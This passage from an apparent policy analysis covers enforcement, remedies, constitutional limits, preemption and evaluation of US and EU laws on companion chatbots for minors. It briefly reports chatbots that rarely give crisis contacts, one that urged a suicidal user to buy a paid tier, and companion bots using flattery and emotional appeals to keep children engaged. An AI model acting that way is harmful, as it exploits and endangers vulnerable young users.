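Suppose an operator earns an extra $40 a year per child by ignoring the rule on memory, because children use the chatbot more and are more likely to subscribe. With 100,000 children, *G* is $4 million. If a prosecutor has a 30 percent chance of discovering the violation, a 50 percent chance of suing once it is discovered and a 60 percent chance of winning, the chance of a penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 percent. The penalty must therefore exceed about $44 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

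California's maximum for negligence in this case is $500 million, so a judge would have to award at least 9 percent of it to deter the operator. New York's 2025 law caps penalties at $5.5 million a year, and the maximum would deter the operator only if the chance of paying it were above 73 percent. With one million children, the operator would gain $40 million, so New York's maximum would not deter a purely profit-seeking operator even if the operator were certain to pay it.

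For the same reason, making a company give up its profits from a violation is too weak a remedy. A company that returns the money only when caught still profits, on average, from breaking the rule. Companies also worry about legal fees, bad publicity and their staff's opinion of them, so the formula probably overstates the fine needed. But it does show that doubling the chance of discovery deters as much as doubling the fine. Regulators can fail at discovery, as New York City did with its hiring law when it missed most of the potential violations that the state comptroller's auditors found.

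A large fine also deters less if the company could never pay it. A company worth $3 million can lose little more to a $50 million penalty than to a $3 million one. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, two days before a coalition of attorneys general notified the court of unresolved safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company. A state can continue a case to enforce its safety laws, but must collect any penalty through the bankruptcy court, alongside other creditors.

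One response is to sue individuals. Kentucky named Character.AI's two founders in its suit, and Florida and Texas named Altman in theirs. Personal liability makes it harder for founders to walk away from a failed company. It could also drive careful people out of the business if it applied to ordinary mistakes, so a legislature might reserve it for executives who knew of a serious violation and let it continue. A legislature could also require small operators to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the operators' safety. The cheapest response is to find violations early, before they affect many children.

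### Inspections and publicity

Some of the best evidence on what changes companies' conduct comes from workplace safety. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which created something close to a trial. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26 percent more. The inspected employers had no detectable loss of jobs or sales and were no less likely to stay in business.

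The study is unusually relevant to user safety because it measured injuries, not just paperwork. Its inspectors looked for known hazards with known repairs, such as a machine without a guard. Nobody has an equally reliable repair for emotional dependence. But some chatbot duties are just as concrete, including the default settings in Adam's Law and the crisis referral, and an inspector can check those with a test account.

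Random selection would also work with a small staff. If an attorney general tested 20 of 60 companion apps at random each year, each app would have a one in three chance of inspection in any year and about a 70 percent chance over three years. The results would show how common violations are across the market, which complaints can't do because they mostly concern well-known products.

Publicity can extend the effect to companies that nobody has inspected. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a threshold, about $40,000 in most regions. Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, where the violations were similar but OSHA issued no press release. Inspections after a press release found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces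 in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

Unlike factories, apps have no physical neighbours, and ChatGPT and Character.AI already get so much coverage that another announcement might change little. Publicity is likely to matter more for the dozens of smaller apps, whose owners may think that no regulator has heard of them. App stores and payment companies, which small operators depend on, would also read the announcements.

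Chatbot companies seem to respond to the threat of enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some had begun to change their policies to prepare for possible investigations. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors before any state had sued it. But private suits, new legislation and bad press came at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

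### Remedies beyond fines

A fine punishes past conduct but leaves the company to decide what to change. A court order or settlement can require specific changes, such as turning memory off for children or keeping a crisis protocol active after a user refuses help, but it binds only one company. Meta's settlement did not cover its competitors, and Levy reports that Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. OpenAI likewise wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Both companies have an obvious interest in industry-wide rules, but teenagers can indeed move to a less restricted product. Orders and settlements therefore work best for faults specific to one company, while a statute should set the minimum requirements for all companies.

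Voluntary changes offer less protection than orders. Character.AI's restrictions on minors are voluntary, and 40 attorneys general warned in the company's bankruptcy case that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A settlement that binds the company's successors would avoid that risk.

A judge cannot easily tell whether a retrained model still complies with an order, so courts can appoint a monitor, an outsider who checks compliance over several years and reports to the judge. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general has proposed monitors, heavy fines and payments to victims for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. Monitors are expensive and may grow too close to the company, so they suit operators that have broken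 an order before or hidden a serious fault. The order should guarantee the monitor access to conversations, because reviewing only documents would repeat the main weakness of California's audits.

Withdrawing a product is the surest way to stop it from doing harm, but it can hurt the people who rely on it. Mills reports that users described grief when Replika restricted its romantic features in February 2023. A court could still order a dangerous chatbot off the market, barring new users at once and giving existing adult users a few weeks' notice, a copy of their conversations and a route to human support. For children, it could first order the operator to remove the harmful feature, and order withdrawal only if that failed.

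An order to delete data removes part of what a company gained by breaking the law. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the photos it had misused and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. A chatbot company that trained a model on children's conversations without permission could lose more by deleting the model than by paying a fine.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has made deleting user data urgent. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stored users' conversations on its servers and planned to sell them. According to Bell's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (2026), officials say the sale would include explicit conversations with children. Deleting all the conversations would protect those children's privacy but could destroy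 evidence that some of their families need. A court could have an independent custodian hold the records connected to deaths, serious injuries and open cases, and order the company to delete the rest.

### Letting injured users sue

A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute without waiting for the government. Under Adam's Law, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can seek damages, legal fees and a court order. The right covers five of the duties:

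- the crisis protocol;
- reminders and similar safeguards;
- the default settings;
- the notice that the child is talking to AI;
- reasonable measures against listed outputs, such as encouraging self-harm.

A family cannot sue under the law over a missing risk assessment, a skipped audit, a poor age check or the misuse of a child's data. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The text mentions only the child's own harm, so parents seeking compensation for a child's death would probably still have to sue under ordinary wrongful-death law, which the statute leaves in place.

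SB 243 is more generous in one respect, because it lets a person injured by a violation claim $1,000 per violation even if the actual loss was smaller. Adam's Law does not repeal that provision, so adults and children can still use it for the duties that SB 243 retains. A child whose main complaint is the absence of a time limit has only the remedy in Adam's Law.

Private suits do not depend on a prosecutor's priorities or budget. Lawyers can also use them to obtain internal documents, which may show that a company knew about a danger. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google more than a year before the first state did. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The ruling gave the companies a reason to settle and other families a legal argument to follow.

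This argument could still fail. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts agree, injured users will have to rely on negligence, consumer law or the new statutes. Legislatures can also settle the question. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) describes a model bill, endorsed by more than 70 organisations, that would classify chatbots as products and set liability standards. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of it.

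The best argument against private suits is that they can reward lawyers for finding technical violations instead of serious harm. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, lets people collect $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless one without proving a loss. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that a company committed a new violation each time it scanned the same worker's finger. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that this exposed it to more than $17 billion in damages, although nobody had shown that the scans had injured its workers. In 2024 the legislature limited damages to one award per person.

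Private suits under the same law also produced results that regulators had not. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about face recognition in photos, and later in 2021 it shut the feature down worldwide. Such suits can change a large company's product, but a badly chosen unit of damages can make the awards far out of proportion to the harm.

Adam's Law largely avoids the Illinois problem because families must prove actual harm and receive no fixed sum for each violation. But weaker cases with real victims may never reach court. A family must show that the operator broke the statute and that the violation, rather than an illness or events at home, caused the injury. Expert witnesses on causation are expensive, and a lawyer who is paid only after winning may refuse the case. The law's provision for legal fees helps only if the family wins.

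Operators may end conversations about suicide because they fear lawsuits. Legislators could make this less likely by letting operators use good results from realistic tests as a defence. That defence should not protect an operator that knew its chatbot was failing in real conversations.

Settlements can also hide a danger to other users. Character.AI and Google settled five families' suits without disclosing the terms, so the public cannot tell whether the companies promised to change the product. Families should be free to settle privately instead of going to trial, but a legislature could require the operator to send the attorney general a confidential copy of any settlement over a child's death or serious injury. It could also void any term in these settlements that stops the family from giving evidence to a regulator.

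## Staying within constitutional limits and fitting with other laws

A company facing a penalty can challenge the state's power to pass the law behind it. American operators have four main arguments: that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, that compulsory notices force them to speak, that age checks burden adults, and that a federal statute protects online services from liability for other people's content. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block a companion chatbot law. The best guides to how courts might rule are a ruling in Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, a series of cases on social media laws, and a dispute over AI-generated nude images.

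### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, and whether such a law survives often depends on which test a court applies. If a rule restricts speech because of its content, courts normally use strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and to choose the least restrictive way to act on it. Few laws pass this test. If a rule burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content, courts use intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important purpose and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that purpose. An ordinary safety rule that does not restrict speech needs only a rational purpose.

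If a chatbot's replies are not speech, even New York's ban on flattery might need only a rational purpose to be constitutional. In Garcia's case, Character.AI's maker compared its characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The comparison could have helped the company, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent games to children. But Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls this result unfortunate.

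Akin Gump's headline overstates the ruling. Conway declined to decide the question at that stage, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* explains. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, but the parties settled in January 2026 without a ruling from a higher court.

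Garcia argued that a chatbot's output is speech only if it reflects a person's intent to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, she relied on a decision in which federal judges refused to recognise the free-speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat. The free-speech group FIRE replies in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that AI is a tool, and that the Constitution protects expression whatever tool people use to create it. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that without such protection, governments could restrict which viewpoints people get from chatbots.

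Branum's concern is a good reason to protect chatbot replies in general, since a state could otherwise forbid chatbots from criticising its governor. But some limits would still be valid, especially for children. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* points out that a chatbot, unlike a bookstore, can encourage a child to fall in love with it and hide this from her parents.

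Even when the speaker is human, a court may treat encouraging suicide differently from assisting it. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had urged people online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. The victims were adults, and a court might allow stronger protections for children. Still, a rule against giving suicide instructions is probably easier to defend in court than one against encouraging suicide.

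The question may soon return to court. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, and a victim's widow disputes it.

The closest challenge to a 2026 AI safety law is a lawsuit by xAI, which makes Grok, against Minnesota's ban on tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it to sue. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The trial judge did not discuss whether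 the ban is constitutional, and the hold is temporary, so the case does not yet show how courts will treat limits on AI output.

### Compulsory notices and reports

The First Amendment also protects people from having to deliver the government's message. In its suit against a Minnesota law on social media warnings, NetChoice (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". The trade group filed a similar suit on 13 November against New York's social media warning labels (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

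NetChoice has already won on this point in Colorado, where a federal judge blocked a law requiring social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of their platforms (Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025)).

The notice that a user is talking to AI is much easier to defend. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising. Nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine, whereas researchers still disagree about how social media affects health. California's required warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors falls between the two because it is mild but still a judgement about the product.

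Risk assessments can raise the same objection. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that one part of California's law on the design of children's online services was probably unconstitutional, because it made companies give opinions on how their services might expose children to harmful material. Adam's Law is in a better position because it requires operators to test their own product and does not make them publish the results. But a lawyer could still argue that it forces operators to write down opinions about harmful speech.

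### Age checks and the rights of adults

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep such material from children, that this power includes checking ages, and that the burden on adults is only incidental.

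This reasoning supports requiring an age check before sexual roleplay with a chatbot. It gives weaker support for requiring one before a chatbot can offer an opinion or ask how the user feels, because children have a right to hear most speech of that kind.

Lower courts disagree about how far to extend the decision:

- In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent for social media during a lawsuit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result but thought the law was probably unconstitutional.
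- In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law on age checks in app stores, and the state appealed, the National Law Review reports.
- In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, attack the decision as a moral panic and blame the 2025 ruling for the spread of such laws.

More rulings are coming. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice challenged New York's law on addictive feeds in November 2026. The group also sued Vermont over a law that requires "proportionate" age assurance and imposes a duty of care. NetChoice complains that Vermont neither defines that standard clearly nor protects a company that picks one method over another, according to *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026).

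Adam's Law and New York's S9051B have an advantage over these statutes, because adults can use a chatbot without an age check if the operator gives everyone the children's version. The check only unlocks extra features. Courts will probably care which features those are, so New York weakens its case by including personal opinions among them. Errors in age checks also matter, because each adult wrongly restricted loses access to lawful speech.

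### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A forum is therefore usually not liable for a user's defamatory post. The protection does not cover content the service helped create.

A chatbot operator has a weak claim to this immunity because its own product writes the replies. The claim is stronger if the chatbot quotes a web page word for word, and at least arguable if a user wrote the chatbot's character, as on Character.AI. An operator whose app uses another company's model could also argue that the model maker provided the words, but the app's own instructions shape each reply.

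The immunity and free-speech arguments also conflict. An operator that claims a reply as its own expression can hardly claim that somebody else provided it. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to TikTok, holding that its recommendations were its own speech and so fell outside Section 230.

Judges have also rejected immunity for harmful design even where users supplied the content. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge sent three cases about young people's mental health towards trial in November 2025. *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that another judge tentatively let California's suit over TikTok's addictive features proceed in February 2026. These trial-court rulings do not bind other courts.

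### Why rules on design often do better

A two-hour limit on a child's chatbot use applies whatever the conversation is about, so a court can judge it without considering what the chatbot said. A ban on flattery applies only to messages with certain content, which makes strict scrutiny more likely. The table applies this distinction to chatbot rules. Its last column contains predictions, since no court has ruled on most of these duties.

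| Rule for minors | Depends on the message? | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and notifications off by default | No | Good |
| Two-hour daily limit | No, but it restricts how much speech a child receives | Fair to good |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Requires one undisputed fact | Good |
| No sexual content | Yes, but states have more power here | Good if narrow |
| No emotional appeals to keep a child talking | Yes, though it resembles a rule on sales tactics | Fair |
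| No flattery or personal opinions | Yes | Poor if replies are speech |

Recent rulings support the distinction only in part. In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's limits on personalised social media feeds for minors (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). TikTok, Meta and YouTube had argued that the limits burdened both their own speech and their users' speech.

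But in December 2025 another judge blocked an Arkansas law against social media features that companies know can cause harm. The judge found that it banned too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Calling a law's target a "design" therefore cannot save the law if almost any way of showing content could count as one. A ban on a specific feature, such as notifications at night, is more likely to survive in court than a ban on whatever turns out to be harmful. Drafters should also put each ban in a separate clause and state that the others survive if a court strikes one down.

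### The dispute over federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Only Congress, or an agency acting under a statute, can displace a state law, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not repeal any. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which is separate from the state's chatbot law (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a court considers the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

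One of the task force's grounds for challenging state laws is that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That will be hard to prove against a chatbot law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

Congress could do much more, but its proposals differ widely.

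| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on child-safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, December 2025 | None directly | Its plan for a federal bill exempts child safety, but the task force could still sue |
| White House offer, June 2026 | State AI regulation for three years | Could suspend chatbot laws |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development for three years | Most would survive |
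| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with no published text | Unknown |
| House plans, November 2026 | Would keep stricter state laws | Stricter state rules would survive |

The White House offer would have traded a three-year block on state AI laws for the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas of people, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Senators wrote the Kids Online Safety Act mainly for social media, games and messaging, so it might not cover a chatbot talking one-on-one with a child. Unless negotiators added an exception, states would have lost their chatbot rules in exchange for federal rules written mainly for other products.

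The June House draft, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, expressly exempts state laws on the use or deployment of AI from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Adam's Law regulates companies that offer chatbots to users, so most of it should not be preempted. But a company that trains its own model might have to retrain it to reduce excessive praise, and could argue that this duty regulates development. A sentence expressly protecting child-safety laws would prevent that dispute.

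The Senate draft would create a duty of care against catastrophic risks for the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe releases, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If the bill preempted every state AI law, children would gain protection from catastrophes but lose state protections against flattery and manipulation. Preemption limited to state laws on catastrophic risks would not affect Adam's Law.

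### One national standard or many state experiments

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. The Justice Department memo that created the task force quotes the President's warning about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which would be especially hard for start-ups. A national law would also protect more children, since only twelve states had companion laws by July 2026. The EU has already chosen uniform rules, and its member countries generally cannot add their own on matters the Digital Services Act covers.

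But Congress has not passed a chatbot safety law, and a freeze without one would leave many children with less protection. A child who was 13 when a three-year freeze began would be 16 when it ended. Roll Call quotes a statement by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who argued that the House draft would turn a minimum into a "federal ceiling". ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes how states have kept legislating despite the order.

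Differing state laws also let researchers compare approaches, which a single national rule would not. California limits excessive praise and New York bans all flattery, so they could test which rule helps teenagers more and which makes chatbots less useful.

However, the states are not fully independent experiments. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. A company could seek the same exemption in Congress, where it would need to win only once instead of state by state.

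The best compromise is probably a federal minimum that states can exceed. Congress could also set a standard format for risk assessments, audits and incident reports, because preparing these separately for each state accounts for much of the repeated cost of compliance. States could still decide how chatbots may interact with children.

### One operator in California, New York and the EU

From July 2027, a small company that offers a companion app in all three places and admits teenagers can meet each of three duties with a single practice.

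| Duty | What the laws require | One practice for all |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | EU: by the first interaction. New York: at the start and every three hours. California: periodically, in language suited to children | A simple notice at the start and at least every three hours |
| Avoid manipulation | EU: no harmful manipulation or exploitation of age. New York: no emotional appeals to stay. California: reasonable measures against discouraging breaks | A neutral goodbye, with no guilt or teasing |
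| Protect age-check data | New York: immediate deletion and no other use. The EU and California's general privacy law: keep and use only what is necessary | Delete the selfie or document as soon as the check ends |

**Proving that a user is an adult** is harder to standardise. California starts with an age signal from the user's device, which may rest on an unchecked birth date. New York does not accept an unchecked birth date as proof of adulthood. The company could require all users to provide a document proving their age, but EU data law discourages collecting more information than the purpose requires, so it will probably need a separate process for New York.

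California and EU law differ more sharply on keeping records of a crisis. California can require a company to preserve a child's conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years. In the EU, people can usually have their data erased, and the law gives particular weight to data collected in childhood. A company may keep records in the EU for legal claims or where European law requires it, but a Californian duty doesn't qualify. A 17-year-old in Paris may therefore have a right to erase a conversation that the company would have to keep if the user were in Los Angeles.

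Following the strictest rule everywhere will not always protect users. If a company applied New York's limit on memory in California, its chatbot would have to ignore earlier signs of self-harm.

### Accepting work done under another law

Adam's Law lets an operator reuse a risk assessment from another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar, but it does not specify who decides whether they are. For example, OpenAI might offer California its yearly assessment under the Digital Services Act. If that assessment covered only ChatGPT's web searches, it would leave out the long personal conversations that concern California most.

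A better clause would accept the outside assessment only if it covers the same features, the same age groups and the current version. The operator would then add a short supplement on anything missing, such as California's required description of test methods. The regulator could publish a list of laws whose assessments it accepts, so that companies do not have to guess.

Medical-device regulators already do something similar through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer covers the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditor checks a common core of requirements and then each country's additional rules. The regulators also assess the audit firms, which matters because one careless audit could otherwise mislead all five countries. A similar program for chatbots would need agreed child-safety standards, which do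 not yet exist.

Legislatures can also write laws that rely on the same technical systems. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed much of an early version of Adam's Law but welcomed the bill's use of the age signal from the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, because companies would not have to build a second system. Other states could accept the same signal for low-risk settings and require a stronger check only for features such as sexual roleplay.

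## Finding out whether the rules reduce harm

A chatbot law that holds up in court may still not make anyone safer. To find out whether it does, evaluators need to check whether operators complied, whether their products changed, whether users then behaved differently, and whether harm fell. A law can achieve one of these without achieving the next. For example, an operator might publish a crisis protocol without improving its chatbot's replies, or improve the replies without persuading anyone to call a helpline.

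None of these questions has a firm answer yet for any chatbot law.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did operators comply? | Checks of notices, protocols and default settings | No systematic count; first SB 243 reports due in July 2027 |
| Did products change? | The same test before and after the law | Several products changed, but nobody has tied this to a law |
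| Did users' behaviour change? | Surveys, usage records and contacts with helplines | No study of a law's effect |
| Did harm fall? | Injuries, hospital visits and deaths | No study of a law's effect |

No published study appears to have run the same test on chatbots before and after New York's 2025 law or California's SB 243 took effect. Liao and colleagues tested companion apps between May and July 2026, when both laws were in force, but they did so in Singapore and had no earlier results for comparison.

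Some measurements from 2025 could still serve as a baseline, since repeating the tests on the same products would show which faults remain. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, published in October 2025, examined 25 chatbots and 75 conversations. Only nine of the chatbots had any age verification. All ten general assistants had a policy on self-harm content, compared with seven of the 15 companion chatbots. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, published in December 2025, found that most of the chatbots it tested rarely gave crisis contacts unless the user asked. One, a character called AI Psychologist on the app CHAI, suggested that a suicidal user upgrade to a paid tier to discuss those thoughts further.

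*When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial about SB 243, argues that paperwork is a poor substitute for such tests. Chu and colleagues likewise note that a company's stated safety policy often does not predict what its product does. The SB 243 reports will not measure harm, but they may at least show how operators detect a crisis because, as ZwillGen points out, the statute requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

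### What companies changed without being forced to

Companies made some of their largest changes before either law was in force, or for reasons that had little to do with it:

- **September 2025.** OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, a month after the Raines sued. The FTC began its inquiry into companion chatbots the same month.
- **3 October 2025.** OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. It later estimated that the new version gave unsatisfactory replies 65 to 80 percent less often in several kinds of sensitive conversation about mental health.
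- **13 October 2025.** Newsom signed SB 243.
- **29 October 2025.** Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, which it did the following month. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) links the decision to lawsuits over teenage suicides.
- **5 November 2025.** New York's law took effect.
- **1 January 2026.** SB 243 took effect.
- **January 2026.** OpenAI began to introduce age prediction.

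A researcher who tested ChatGPT in September 2025 and again in December would probably have found much better replies the second time. New York could have credited its law for the improvement, even though OpenAI had released an update a month before the law took effect. Models were also improving anyway. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, chatbots now respond much better than earlier versions did when a simulated young person states suicidal thoughts explicitly.

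A study can also underestimate a law's effect by starting its measurements too late. Companies knew about New York's law from May 2025, and Character.AI made its announcement 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243. If the coming laws influenced that decision, a researcher who took the first measurement on 4 November would have missed part of their effect. The baseline should therefore begin before a legislature passes a bill, or at least several months before the duties start.

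The effects of New York's S9051B, which comes into force on 1 January 2027, will be just as hard to isolate. By then OpenAI will be defending itself against the eight states that sued it in October, and Character.AI may have a new owner. Any improvement in early 2027 could come from the law, the lawsuits, the bankruptcy or a new model.

### Why counting deaths will not work

Preventing suicide is the main purpose of these laws, but the number of youth suicides is too small to show whether the laws reduce deaths. Suppose a state has about 250 youth suicides a year. Even if nothing changes, the count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √250, or 16. The difference between two years has a larger standard deviation of about √(250 + 250), or 22.

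Researchers usually want no more than a 5 percent risk of mistaking chance for a real change, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that is real. Together, these conditions require a difference of about 2.8 standard deviations:

2.8 × √(250 + 250) ≈ 63 deaths

Comparing the year before the law with the year after would reliably detect an effect only if the law prevented about a quarter of all youth suicides in the state. The same formula works for any starting figure. The national total in the table, about 49,000 suicides in 2023, comes from *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. The other starting figures are illustrations.

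| Suicides per year before the law | Smallest fall that one year would reliably reveal | Share of all suicides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 250 | 63 | 25% |
| 500 | 89 | 18% |
| 49,000 (United States, all ages) | 880 | 2% |

These thresholds are optimistic because they account only for random variation. Suicide rates also depend on the economy, drugs, access to guns and other factors. Between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, suicides in the United States rose by about 2,200, two and a half times the threshold in the last row.

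Suppose chatbots contribute to 5 percent of the state's 250 youth suicides a year, and a chatbot law prevents half of those. It would save about six lives a year, a very good result for one law, but detecting a fall of that size would take roughly 100 years of data from before the law and another 100 from after it. So neither a study that finds no significant fall in deaths after a year or two nor a government announcement of 20 fewer deaths is evidence of whether the law worked.

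Regulators will have to rely on outcomes that are more common and closer to what the law changes. Four seem most useful:

- **Harmful replies in test conversations.** If a chatbot's failure rate fell from 20 to 10 percent, about 200 independent conversations before the law and 200 after would be enough to detect it.
- **Contacts with human help.** Operators could ask users a day after a referral whether they contacted anyone, and helplines could ask callers whether a chatbot had referred them.
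- **Teenagers' own reports.** A survey could ask whether a chatbot had encouraged secrecy, cost them sleep or replaced time with friends. Detecting a fall from 5 to 2.5 percent would take about 900 teenagers in each round, and a fall from 5 to 4 percent about 6,700.
- **Hospital visits for self-harm.** These are much more common than deaths. With 10,000 visits a year, the formula gives a detectable fall of about 400, or 4 percent, though hospitals would need to ask about chatbots to connect any change to them.

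An intermediate outcome can improve while users end up worse off. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a randomised trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. Similarly, a chatbot that always recites a helpline number might score well on referrals while driving users away. Harmful replies are the best outcome to measure first because nobody benefits from a chatbot that encourages self-harm, whereas a rise in referrals or a fall in screen time is only good if users end up better off.

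### Separating a law's effect from everything else

The cheapest design is to repeat a product test several times before and after a deadline. Testers would open consumer accounts from inside the state and use the same simulated users each time, plus some new ones. Three or four rounds before the deadline would show whether the product was already improving. Less than a month remains to collect a baseline for New York's new law, and almost seven months remain for most of the duties in Adam's Law.

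The main problem with this design is that the operator may release a better model at about the same time. Testers can partly control for this by also measuring something the law does not cover, such as the quality of medical advice to adults. If that advice improves as much as the replies to children in crisis, general progress is the likelier explanation. Liao and colleagues warn that companion apps change without public version numbers, so testers should also record the date of every conversation.

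Operators may also train their chatbots on the test, a problem that secret questions reduce but may not remove. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which companies compete for benchmark scores. Keeping the questions private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Because the companies were simulated, the result is not a forecast of how real ones will behave, but it is a reason to check test scores against real conversations.

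Another design compares states that adopt laws at different times. Researchers would measure the change in a state with a new law and subtract the change in states without one. Lang and colleagues used a version of this method to study age checks on adult sites. Tobey and colleagues list New York, California and Hawaii as the states with AI companion laws in effect by September 2026, with Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington following in 2027.

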